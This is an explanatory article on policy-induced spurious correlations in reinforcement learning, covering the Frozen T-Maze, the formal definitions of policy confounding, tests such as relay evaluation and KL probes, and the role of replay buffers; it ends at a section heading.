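# Mitigations for policy-induced spurious correlations in reinforcement learning: exploration, varied data and representation regularisation

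## What is a policy-induced correlation, and why do trained agents come to rely on it?

A policy-induced correlation is a statistical link between what an agent observes and what happens next that exists only because of how the agent behaves. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. As training goes on, it settles into one way of doing the task and sees little else. Within that limited experience, a feature can perfectly predict the right action without determining it. A neural network trained on this experience may come to depend on the feature, and the agent then fails when something pushes it off its usual path. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek named this policy confounding and defined it formally in *Bad Habits* (2023), and the final version appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2024. Proposed remedies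 range from a different learning algorithm to more varied training data.

### States, policies and values

At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. A state usually consists of several variables, such as the agent's position or the colour of a light. If the current observation leaves out relevant information, the state has to be the whole history of observations and actions so far.

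A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of the agent. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards discounted. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

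For a small problem, the agent can store its value estimates in a table with one entry per state. Larger problems have too many states for that, so practitioners use function approximation, in which a neural network takes the state variables as input and outputs a value or a set of action probabilities. As Suau (2024) explains in *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, this is attractive because a network can learn the structure of a problem and make sensible predictions even for states the agent has never encountered. To do this, the network has to treat some states as alike, and it does so by ignoring some of the variables. The part of the available information that the policy retains and uses is called its state representation.

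On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Off-policy methods, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), also learn from data collected by earlier or other policies, and they typically store this data in a replay buffer.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example in *Bad Habits* is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. At the far right are two goal cells, one green and one purple. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. It also receives −0.1 at every time step, which encourages it to take the shortest route. The agent always observes its own location but sees the signal only at the start, though it can remember past observations.

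It looks as though the agent must carry the signal in memory all the way to the end, since it can't otherwise tell which goal pays. Early in training this is true. But consider an agent that has found a shortest path to each goal and sticks to the two of them. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path; after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower one. The paths share no cell after the start. An agent on the upper path must therefore have seen green, and its location alone now settles where to go. It can drop the signal from the second step onward and still collect the maximum return. (The maze has other shortest paths. The shortcut works only if the two that the agent settles on do not overlap.)

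The upper path is correlated with the green signal only because the policy sends the agent up after green and down after purple. The maze itself allows an agent that has seen purple to take the upper path.

The word "confounding" comes from statistics, where a confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Suau's thesis uses a textbook example in which foot size correlates strongly with reading ability among children of mixed ages, because age affects both. In the maze, the policy is the confounder. It influences variables in both current and later states, so it can create correlations between them that would vanish under a different policy. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made PPO-trained agents slip from one path to the other, the agents could no longer pick the right goal.

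### The formal definition

The definition of a policy-induced correlation compares two standards for a state representation. The function $\Phi$ keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. States that agree on all the kept variables are indistinguishable under $\Phi$ and form an equivalence class, $\{s\}^{\Phi}$.

A Markov representation keeps enough to predict rewards and next states whatever policy the agent follows. For any action $a$, any two states $x$ and $y$ in the same equivalence class, and any class $C$ that the agent might land in next,

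$$R(x, a) = R(y, a)$$

and

$$\sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid x, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid y, a).$$

The first equation means that the kept variables determine the reward. The second means that they also determine the probability of each next representation. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any further variable would break one of these conditions. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal $X_0$ and the current location $L_t$.

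A π-Markov representation has to satisfy the same two conditions only on the states that one policy $\pi$ visits, and only for the actions that $\pi$ takes there, which is a much weaker requirement. Under the optimal policy of the T-Maze, $L_t$ alone meets it from the second step on. In the extreme case of a policy that keeps the agent standing still, the agent always receives the same reward in the same place, so even a representation with no variables is π-Markov.

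To say when a representation leans on the policy, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from causal inference. It marks the difference between observing that a variable has some value and intervening to give it that value. Write $z$ for the values of the kept variables at one step and $z'$ for their values at the next. Then $\operatorname{do}(z)$ means setting the kept variables to $z$ and considering every state compatible with those values, including states that the policy never visits. A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some $z$, $z'$ and action $a$,

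$$R^{\pi}(z, a) \neq R^{\pi}(\operatorname{do}(z), a)$$

or

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a) \neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(z' \mid \operatorname{do}(z), a).$$

Take the representation that keeps only location, and suppose that the agent is at the green goal at step 8. Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ the reward is certain to be +1, because the agent only ever arrives there after a green signal:

$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8 = \text{green goal}) = +1.$$

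Now place the agent at the green goal by intervention. The signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be either value:

$$R^{\pi^*}(\operatorname{do}(L_8 = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1.$$

The two expressions differ, so the optimal policy confounds the location-only representation.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a second example, a corridor called Key2Door with cells numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 2 and has to fetch a key from the beginning of the corridor, then walk to a door at the far end. It earns a reward of +1 for opening the door with the key and nothing without it. An agent that always fetches the key first will have it whenever it is in cell 3 or beyond, so it can use its location to infer whether it has the key. If the same agent starts in cell 6 without the key, it will head straight for the door. This shortcut is available even though, in this version,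 the agent can see at every step whether it has the key and doesn't need to remember anything.

*Bad Habits* proves three results about these definitions. Proposition 1 states that for any policy and any minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no more variables, and sometimes fewer. It can need fewer because a policy that never takes certain actions never reaches certain states, so a variable that matters only in those states becomes redundant.

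By Theorem 1, a π-Markov representation can use fewer variables than a minimal Markov representation only if the policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the kept variables would predict rewards and transitions equally well across every state compatible with them, visited or not. The representation would then be Markov, which is impossible because, by definition, no Markov representation is smaller than a minimal one.

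Even an optimal policy can make a needed variable redundant. In the T-Maze, an agent following an optimal policy chooses its action based on the signal, and that action changes where it goes, so its location then carries the same information as the signal. Suau and colleagues conclude that the states an optimal policy visits tend to contain a lot of redundant information, particularly in tasks where past actions strongly influence future states.

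### Ignoring what matters and using what doesn't

In the T-Maze, the shortcut is to ignore a variable that the task requires. An agent can also come to rely on something irrelevant, because by Proposition 2 the smallest representation that works under a given policy may include variables that appear in no minimal Markov representation.

Suau and colleagues give an example called "Watch the Time". An agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal worth +1, and loses 0.1 whenever it steps on a pink cell. It observes its location and the current time step. If the agent acts at random, only its location helps predict the reward at step 10. If it follows a fixed route, the time step predicts that reward equally well, because the agent is always in the same cell at step 10. The optimal policy can then choose actions from the time step alone, such as right at step 1 and up at step 2. But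 if the agent is delayed by one step, it will take every later action one step too early.

The example has a real precedent in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with rewards for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, showed heavy reliance on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, since these scroll backwards as the character advances. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1052 to 1141 for one network architecture and from 1130 to 1250 for another, a gain of roughly 10%, with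 a standard deviation between runs of 40. This shows that the timer hurt transfer to new levels, but it doesn't directly measure what happens when a Sonic agent strays from its usual route through a level it knows.

The two kinds of shortcut can occur together. An agent that steers only by a timer uses an irrelevant variable and ignores its location, which it needs. But the two kinds need different remedies. A designer who notices that a policy depends on a timer can cover the timer. Covering location would not fix the T-Maze agent, because any good policy must use location. The problem there is the missing signal, so a remedy has to make the network retain the signal even when recent experience gives it no reason to.

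It is less clear how common either shortcut is outside toy problems. Suau and colleagues built their grid worlds as teaching examples and said that measuring the extent of the phenomenon in realistic settings was beyond the scope of their paper. They do cite earlier findings that fit the theory, including those of Song and colleagues. They also cite a 2018 review of Atari game-playing agents, in which Machado and colleagues explained that memorised sequences of actions can score well because the games are fully deterministic.

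### Why training leads there

On the states that the optimal policy visits, an agent that keeps the signal and an agent that drops it earn the same return. The training objective therefore favours neither, and the network learns whichever is easier. In the first version of their paper (June 2023), Suau and colleagues write that once the agent has committed to a policy, it may exclude the redundant variables if keeping them takes extra "effort". Dropping them can help when memory, computing power or data are scarce, as long as the agent never has to leave its path.

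A lookup table avoids the problem because it has separate entries for "upper path after green" and "upper path after purple", and updating one leaves the other unchanged. Whatever the agent learned about the rare combination during early exploration is still in the table at the end of training. If the agent never visited a state, though, the table holds only an initial guess for it. Some methods for tabular problems do merge states, but normally before learning a policy, when no policy exists to create misleading correlations. A neural network merges states while it learns. Its ability to ignore variables lets it scale but also exposes it to the shortcut.

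Early in training the agent tries many different actions, so its trajectories vary and its location is a poor predictor of the signal. Suau and colleagues argue that there is little to worry about while the policy is still changing, and that the danger comes once the agent has converged and the same few trajectories fill the training data. The network may then forget that the signal used to matter, as neural networks are known to forget what they are no longer trained on. On-policy methods are the most exposed because all their data come from the policy that has just converged. The confounding can also begin before convergence, and may then stop the agent from improving further. Suau and colleagues hypothesise that this partly explains the "primacy bias" that Nikishin and colleagues reported in 2022, in which agents trained heavily on poor early data have trouble recovering.

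Suau's 2025 paper describes the late stage in more detail. Networks learn from small batches of samples. When the policy is nearly fixed, all the samples in a batch that look alike under the agent's representation may come from one underlying state. In the T-Maze, every "upper path" sample would be a green one. The update then strengthens the actions the agent already takes, which narrows the next batch further. In the extreme, the policy becomes deterministic, the probability of some state-action pairs falls to zero, and correcting the error would take an infeasibly large number of samples.

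Computing a Markov representation is intractable in general, and Suau's thesis notes that finding a lossless grouping of states is often as hard as solving the original task. Standard methods therefore maximise return over whatever trajectories the agent produces, without requiring the representation to be Markov.

### Neighbouring problems

Three other problems are so similar to policy confounding that researchers often discuss them together, but evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to another.

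Some correlations are built into the training environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end. In a maze variant, agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. These correlations hold for every policy because the designers put them in the levels. Breaking them requires changing the levels, whereas more varied behaviour can break the link between path and signal in the T-Maze.

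Work on planted correlations has grown since. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments that differ from the training ones, and tries to predict an agent's behaviour from its pipeline. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that also reports experiments, tests a more direct approach, a modified version of PPO that receives only 4 core state features and none of the 8 spurious ones. This works if someone already knows which features are spurious, but it would not help in the T-Maze, where the shortcut uses a core feature.

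Policy confounding also differs from hidden confounding in logged data, where a learner studies recordings of another agent, the demonstrator, whose choices depended on something the recordings omit. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the Atari game Pong. The demonstrator sees the whole screen and tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, but the learner's view masks the opponent. Centre shots therefore look better in the recordings than they are, and DQN learners trained on these recordings failed to find an effective policy. The learner never had access to the opponent's position, and more recordings of the same kind would not supply it. In policy confounding, the agent had access to the relevant variable but stopped using it, and the misleading correlation comes from the agent's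 own behaviour.

The last distinction is between out-of-distribution and out-of-trajectory generalisation. Out-of-distribution generalisation means coping with conditions unlike those in training, including new layouts, physics and goals. Out-of-trajectory generalisation is the special case in which the environment stays the same but the agent has to act well after being moved off its usual trajectories. Suau and colleagues explain the difference with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. This is an out-of-trajectory failure because the route through the printer room was always open and the robot had handled both errands many times. A wet floor or a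 request for a glass of water would be new to the robot, so handling either would require out-of-distribution generalisation in the broader sense.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a blocked corridor is itself a change to the office, as the paper acknowledges. The ice also changes the T-Maze. The distinction depends on whether the change takes the agent anywhere it could not have gone before. Suau and colleagues designed the ice so that slipping has the same effect as moving down twice from the upper cell or up twice from the lower one, and both moves were possible in the original maze. A poor score on the ice therefore suggests a problem with the agent's representation. It is harder to interpret a poor score on a new level, because unfamiliar scenery or physics could cause one even in an agent with no policy-induced shortcut.

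## How can one tell that a policy relies on such a correlation?

An ordinary test runs the trained agent in its training environment from the usual starting states and averages the return over many episodes. The agent's own policy chooses the actions, so the agent mostly visits the states it was visiting at the end of training. A T-Maze agent that has dropped the signal therefore scores as well as one that remembers it, however many episodes the tester runs.

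*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) illustrates how few states such a test covers. It compares agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. An agent that had adapted its model to its own behaviour met no novel states during evaluation, and the model's error stayed low throughout. Agents that trained offline, without feedback from their own actions, drifted into unfamiliar states and could not recover. An ordinary test can therefore reveal gaps in an offline agent's experience, but an agent that learned from its own behaviour tends to stay within the states it knows.

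Checking the agent's value estimates doesn't help much either. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give a small example in which a network treats two states, $s_2$ and $s_3$, as one. The agent lands in $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and in $s_3$ with the small probability $\epsilon$. A certain action earns $+2$ in $s_2$ but $-2/\epsilon$ in $s_3$. While the agent almost never takes that action, the two states have nearly the same value, and nothing in its experience gives it a reason to separate them. Suppose it then discovers the $+2$ and starts taking the action in both states. Ignoring discounting, its expected return becomes

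$$(1-\epsilon)\cdot 2 + \epsilon \cdot \left(-\frac{2}{\epsilon}\right) = -2\epsilon,$$

which is below zero. The merger was harmless only under the old policy.

A tester has to break the suspected correlation, either by moving the agent somewhere it would not normally go or by changing what it observes.

### Forcing the agent off its route

Suau and colleagues built three gridworlds for this purpose, each with a training version and an altered evaluation version. The evaluation version of the Frozen T-Maze adds the patch of ice.

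Key2Door has two versions, and a failure is easier to interpret in the second. In the 2024 paper, the agent cannot see whether it holds the key and has to work this out from its past locations. Training episodes begin at the left end of the corridor, and evaluation episodes begin in the second-to-last cell. The state is therefore the agent's whole history, and a history that begins near the door never occurs in training. In Suau's 2025 version, the agent can see whether it holds the key, and evaluation starts in cell 6. The agent could have reached cell 6 without the key in training by walking right from the start, and its observation includes the information it needs.

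Diversion has no memory component. The grid has two rows and seven columns, and the agent observes eight binary inputs, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row input is constant along that route and the policy can ignore it. The evaluation version blocks the top row partway along, which forces the agent into the bottom row. An agent that attends only to its column will then take the same action there as it would in the same column of the top row.

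Suau and colleagues tested their agents at regular intervals during training, with 10 random seeds. In all three gridworlds, the PPO agents' return on the altered version at first rose along with their return on the training version, then fell once the agents had committed to one route. The early rise shows that the agents were able to learn the altered tasks, including Key2Door with its odd starting history. Testing only at the end of training would not have shown whether the agents had lost this ability or never had it.

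Forced deviation requires someone to think of a suitable deviation in advance, one that leads only to states the agent could have reached in the original environment. Even then, a drop in return doesn't show which variable the policy has stopped using.

### Changing one variable and holding the rest fixed

To check that policy confounding was the cause, Suau and colleagues (2024) took the stack of the past 10 observations that a T-Maze agent receives and changed only the signal in it, from green to purple. They then fed both versions to the policy network and compared the action probabilities.

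Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the network outputs the probabilities $P(a)$ for the original stack and $Q(a)$ for the altered one, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if a policy goes up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 after green, and the flip swaps these probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms).

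Suau and colleagues computed this for every cell except the two goals, at four points in training. At step 0 the signal had almost no influence anywhere, with values on the order of $10^{-6}$. After 10,000 steps it had a strong influence in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. That influence had weakened by 30,000 steps and was gone by 100,000, while the influence at the starting cell kept growing. The finished agent used the signal for its first move and only its location after that.

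This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fall in return on the ice, because it identifies the neglected variable and shows that the agent once used it. But a low reading alone isn't enough to show a shortcut. In the top right cell, the readings at step 0 and step 100,000 look alike, and only the readings between them distinguish a policy that hasn't yet learned to use the signal from one that has stopped using it. A low reading in the middle of the maze may also be harmless, since moving right can be the correct action after either signal.

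In 2025, Suau repeated the test in all three gridworlds on agents trained with two learning signals. The agents that failed the altered versions were the same ones that stopped responding to the relevant variable. In the T-Maze, averaged over 100 episodes, they largely ignored the signal after 100,000 steps except at the start. They had also become nearly deterministic, always taking the top path after green and the bottom path after purple. In Diversion, they had learned to ignore the row input after 10,000 steps.

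The method requires a variable that the tester can change without changing anything else. This is easy when the signal is one bit, but hard when the agent sees a screen full of pixels. Saliency maps are a common substitute, but they can mislead because they show which pixels affect the output, not what the network does with them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes a 2024 finding by Delfosse and colleagues about PPO agents playing Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. Their performance dropped when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

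### Relay evaluation

In relay evaluation, other agents supply the deviations, so nobody has to invent them. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, let one trained agent, the "stranger", control a simulated robot first and then had the agent under test take over midway. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The stranger produces 200 trajectories, and the tester keeps the 100 with the highest return.
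2. The tester samples five states from each of these.
3. The agent under test starts from each state and has to keep going for 500 steps.
4. It fails if the simulator ends the episode early, which normally means that the robot has fallen over.

The stranger went on to reach a high return from each of these states, so at least one policy can do so. Lan and colleagues call such states controllable. As a baseline, they also restarted each stranger from its own midway states.

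They trained 160 agents, 10 for each of four algorithms in each of four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The algorithms were PPO, two off-policy methods called soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, and variants of PPO designed to withstand small errors in observations. The table gives failure rates for the three standard algorithms. The first number in each cell is the rate from the agents' own midway states, and the second is the rate from the states of other agents trained with the same algorithm and a different random seed.

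| Task | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% → 38.0% | 0.62% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% → 26.9% | 0.31% → 36.9% | 0.00% → 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% → 32.6% | 0.53% → 19.8% | 0.85% → 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% → 2.7% | 1.11% → 10.0% | 1.03% → 3.5% |

From ordinary starting positions, the SAC agents failed on Humanoid only 0.62% of the time, so a standard benchmark would have revealed almost no problem. Ant is the exception in the table, and Lan and colleagues attribute this to its four legs, which make it hard to knock over. The results also vary widely around the averages; the 38.0% for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9 points.

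Two further checks make the result more convincing. Lan and colleagues considered whether the simulator was ending episodes too eagerly, so they let the SAC agents continue after a "fall" on Humanoid and counted a failure only if the return stayed below 500, where about 2,800 was normal. The failure rate was still 31%. The PPO variants, which tolerate small observation errors, did little better than the standard algorithms, with failure rates of 77.0% on Humanoid and 76.2% on Walker2d from the states of their own kind. Tolerance to noise is evidently a different property from being able to take over from a stranger. (Lan and colleagues also brought the failure rates down considerably by changing where training episodes start.)

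### Do relay failures show a shortcut?

Relay evaluation fits the definition of an out-of-trajectory test, since the physics, the robot and the reward stay the same. Suau and colleagues (2024) class the failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The simulated tasks are deterministic, so an agent with a fixed policy can memorise the best action for each state it meets, and may rely on irrelevant features of its usual posture to do so. The relay results are compatible with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the agents never learned to handle the relay states.

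Much of the evidence suggests that agents fail after taking over because the states are unfamiliar to them. Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six Humanoid agents in two dimensions and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture, so an agent taking over had to correct the robot's posture before it could run normally. Most failures came soon after the takeover. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents on Humanoid, 30.7% had failed within 100 steps and 38.0% within 500.

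The agents' value estimates support the same conclusion. On Humanoid, the SAC agents' estimates averaged about 590 on their own states, 305 on strangers' states where they then succeeded, and 103 on strangers' states where they failed. Nothing would lower the value estimate of a T-Maze agent that relies on its location instead of the signal. The Humanoid estimates did drop, which suggests that the networks detected something unusual about the states even though the policies couldn't handle it.

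Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Lan and colleagues gave SAC an unlimited replay buffer, which kept every experience from training, the failure rate on Humanoid fell only from 38.0% to 34.1%, and on Walker2d it rose. If the agents had once seen the relevant states and then lost the ability to handle them, keeping the old data should have helped more.

None of this rules out a shortcut in particular agents. Lan and colleagues did not vary one input at a time or run the relay at successive stages of training, as Suau and colleagues did with their altered gridworlds. A more informative experiment would give the same states to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network) of the test agent. If an early checkpoint kept its balance where the finished agent fell, the agent would have lost an ability during training, and unfamiliarity alone could not explain the failure.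 *Thinking Seeds* (2026) runs a relay between checkpoints of a language model, but to find better answers rather than to diagnose failures.

### Evidence from larger systems

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) proposes "sticky actions" to detect memorisation in Atari agents. With some probability, the emulator ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. The paper applies this test to the Brute, an algorithm that stores the histories it has tried and replays the best one found so far, with occasional random actions to look for something better. At a probability of 25%, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 on *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 on *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores hardly changed, going from 3,501 to 3,123 on *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 on *Space Invaders*.

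Each DQN agent trained and played under the same condition, so the figures show that sticky actions barely make the games harder for an agent that reacts to the screen, but not that a DQN agent trained without sticky actions could withstand them. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, reproduced in the review, comes closer to a forced deviation. Agents that had memorised their play did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness, while agents that had trained with some randomness held up better. According to the review, random starting positions are a weak check, because the game stays deterministic after the start and an agent that has memorised its play can still do well.

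He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar pattern in a planning system. MuZero, which matched the best programs at Go and chess, learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible actions. He and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game *Breakout*. From states that the agents visited, they considered every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards the real simulator gave. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the value error is

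$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|,$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $u$ the predicted one and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The less likely a sequence was under MuZero's own policy, the larger the error. The trend seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy was becoming more deterministic.

In ordinary play MuZero largely avoids these errors, because a learned policy guides its search towards actions to which the policy already gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in *Breakout* and in Lunar Lander, one of the control tasks. As with the relay, this evidence comes from deviations within the same environment, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on a misleading feature or lacks data.

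Other evidence comes from changing the environment, and it supports weaker conclusions about policy-induced correlations. Song and colleagues (2019) coined the term observational overfitting for agents that fit irrelevant features of what they see while the underlying task stays fixed. They model an observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $f(s)$ is the part that stays the same across all levels, $g_\theta(s)$ is a part such as background texture that changes with the level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two. A tester can then keep the task fixed, change only $g_\theta$, and measure how much return the agent loses. In a simple linear control problem with 100 useful dimensions and 1,000 irrelevant ones by default, the loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

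In this construction $g_\theta(s)$ depends directly on the state, so the correlation between the two is built into the environment and holds within one level whatever the agent does. The timer in *Sonic*, by contrast, indicates the character's position only while the agent keeps to its usual pace.

The same caution applies to a much larger set of tests from 2025. Blüml and colleagues released more than 224 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. In one version of *Freeway*, for instance, the cars the player must dodge stand still. If a simplified game lowers an agent's score, added difficulty can't be the reason. On 15 games, more than 120 people practised the original and then played a variation, and their scores rose clearly on 13. The agents mostly scored worse on the variations. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent least affected, lost more than half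 its performance on 10 of the 15.

Human success shows that the variations are not harder, but a network might still fail on stationary cars only because it has never seen any. The Pong variation is a more specific test because it freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent, removing the one cue that earlier work had suggested agents rely on. However, the paddle's position correlates with the ball's because the game makes the opponent follow the ball whatever the agent does. The agents had trained with sticky actions at 25%, but more variety in their own behaviour would not have removed this correlation.

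## Does the choice of learning algorithm matter?

Learning algorithms differ in how long they keep their data. In the 2024 gridworld experiments, PPO collected 128 steps with its current policy, made three passes over them and threw them away. It has to do this because its update estimates an average over the current policy's own behaviour. DQN instead learns a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, its training target is

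$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target depends on the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next, so transitions from a poor early policy are still usable, and DQN trains on random samples from its whole replay buffer.

The buffer is normally a queue in which each new transition replaces the oldest. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) note in *Endpoint Replay* that most popular off-policy algorithms still use DQN's original setup, a queue of the last one million transitions with uniform sampling.

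### Replay keeps early experience in the training data

While a T-Maze agent is exploring, it sometimes takes the upper path after a purple signal. If those trips stay in the replay buffer, they keep appearing in training batches long after the agent has stopped making them. Location does not predict the right goal on those trips, so a network that discards the signal gets them wrong, and training corrects it.

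The 2024 results fit this account. Suau and colleagues found that DQN, unlike PPO, still performed optimally long after it had converged, in both the original and the altered version of all three gridworlds.

This comparison alone doesn't show that replay made the difference, because DQN and PPO also learn different quantities and explore differently. DQN began by choosing every action at random and phased out random actions over the first 20,000 steps, while PPO relied on an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping its action probabilities spread out. A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the size of DQN's buffer. DQN coped with the ice in the T-Maze when the buffer could hold 100,000 experiences, but with room for only 10,000, its return on the ice fell after the exploration phase, much as PPO's had. Buffer size affected DQN in the other two gridworlds as well.

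The exploration schedule explains why a buffer of 10,000 transitions was too small. Random actions ended at step 20,000, so by step 30,000 the small buffer had lost every exploratory transition and held only data from recent, similar policies. The large buffer still held some exploratory data at step 100,000. The old data protected DQN, and an off-policy method that discards it is about as vulnerable to policy-induced spurious correlations as PPO.

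Keeping old data can slow learning, though. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) separates two sources of error when an agent evaluates its current policy from a buffer. Sampling old and new experience equally reduces the error from finite data. Favouring recent experience gives better coverage of the situations the current policy encounters and can speed up learning. Shortening the buffer for speed may therefore remove the data that keeps a shortcut from forming.

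### Replay cannot supply what the agent never did

SAC and TD3 are off-policy methods with large buffers, but they still failed often in the 2023 relay tests. Lan and colleagues trained them for three million steps with a buffer that held one million. Enlarging SAC's buffer to hold all three million steps did not fix its failures and lowered the agents' ordinary return.

SAC failed less often than PPO in these tests, but this is weak evidence that off-policy learning helps. The PPO agents had only one million steps of training, and on Ant, TD3 failed more often than PPO. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC's advantage over the others comes from the entropy term in its objective, which encourages exploration.

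The gridworld and relay results are compatible. In a small maze, 20,000 steps of partly random behaviour can reach nearly every combination of signal and location, so a buffer only has to preserve them. A humanoid robot can run in many postures, and an agent's early movements are unlikely to include the gait of another trained agent. A larger buffer can prevent forgetting, but it doesn't add states that the agent never visited.

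### Choosing what to store and replay

Recent work has looked for ways to make better use of a buffer than a plain queue does. Panahi and colleagues compress experience as it leaves a small recent buffer, keeping a chain of longer jumps in which each jump ends where another begins. They found that keeping scattered representative transitions fails. DQN-style training updates the value of one state towards the estimated value of the next, and if no stored transition starts from that next state, nothing corrects its estimate. With 10 to 50 times less storage, their method matched a standard large buffer in a simulated pinball game and on 12 Atari games. These tests measured only ordinary scores, so whether a compressed history also protects against shortcuts is an open question. To do so, it would have to reach back to the period when the agent was still exploring.

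*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) addresses a problem very close to policy confounding. As learning succeeds, near-identical routine transitions fill the replay buffer, and the agent rarely samples the unusual ones before they drop out. The method scores each transition by its distance from the bulk of the buffer. By default, the score is the squared standardised value of the feature with the heaviest tails. Each batch combines high-scoring transitions with uniformly sampled ones.

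Prioritised replay methods usually weight each update to compensate for the changed sampling frequency. Saxena and Scheinker found that full compensation exactly cancelled the benefit of prioritisation, so they omitted the weights and accepted a different training objective. Omitting them also makes sense for policy confounding. On the agent's usual trajectories, a policy that uses the shortcut earns as much reward as one that doesn't, so full compensation would restore an objective that barely distinguishes the two.

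The default score would probably miss the case that matters in the T-Maze, because purple signals and visits to the upper path are each common and only their combination is rare. Saxena and Scheinker had a similar problem with a simulated three-joint arm that had to push an object around an obstacle. No single transition looked unusual, so they scored short stretches of behaviour relative to their goal. Success on the rare tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.69, compared with 0.74 for a version given labels identifying the rare data. The experiment used a fixed log of behaviour and did not force a trained agent off its route.

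### The primacy bias and resets

Old data can also do harm, as in the primacy bias, where agents struggle to recover from their early experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. SAC collected 100 data points on a four-legged running task, was updated 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

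In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh network that started with the failed agent's buffer learned quickly. The buffer held enough information for a good policy, but the first network could not use it, so varied data is not always enough.

The remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers periodically while keeping the buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) from 501 to 656. The experiments measured only ordinary return, so they do not test whether policy confounding contributes to the bias. Resets seem unlikely to help the T-Maze agent with the small buffer, because the reset network would relearn the task from the same narrow data, in which location still predicts the goal.

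### The advantage function

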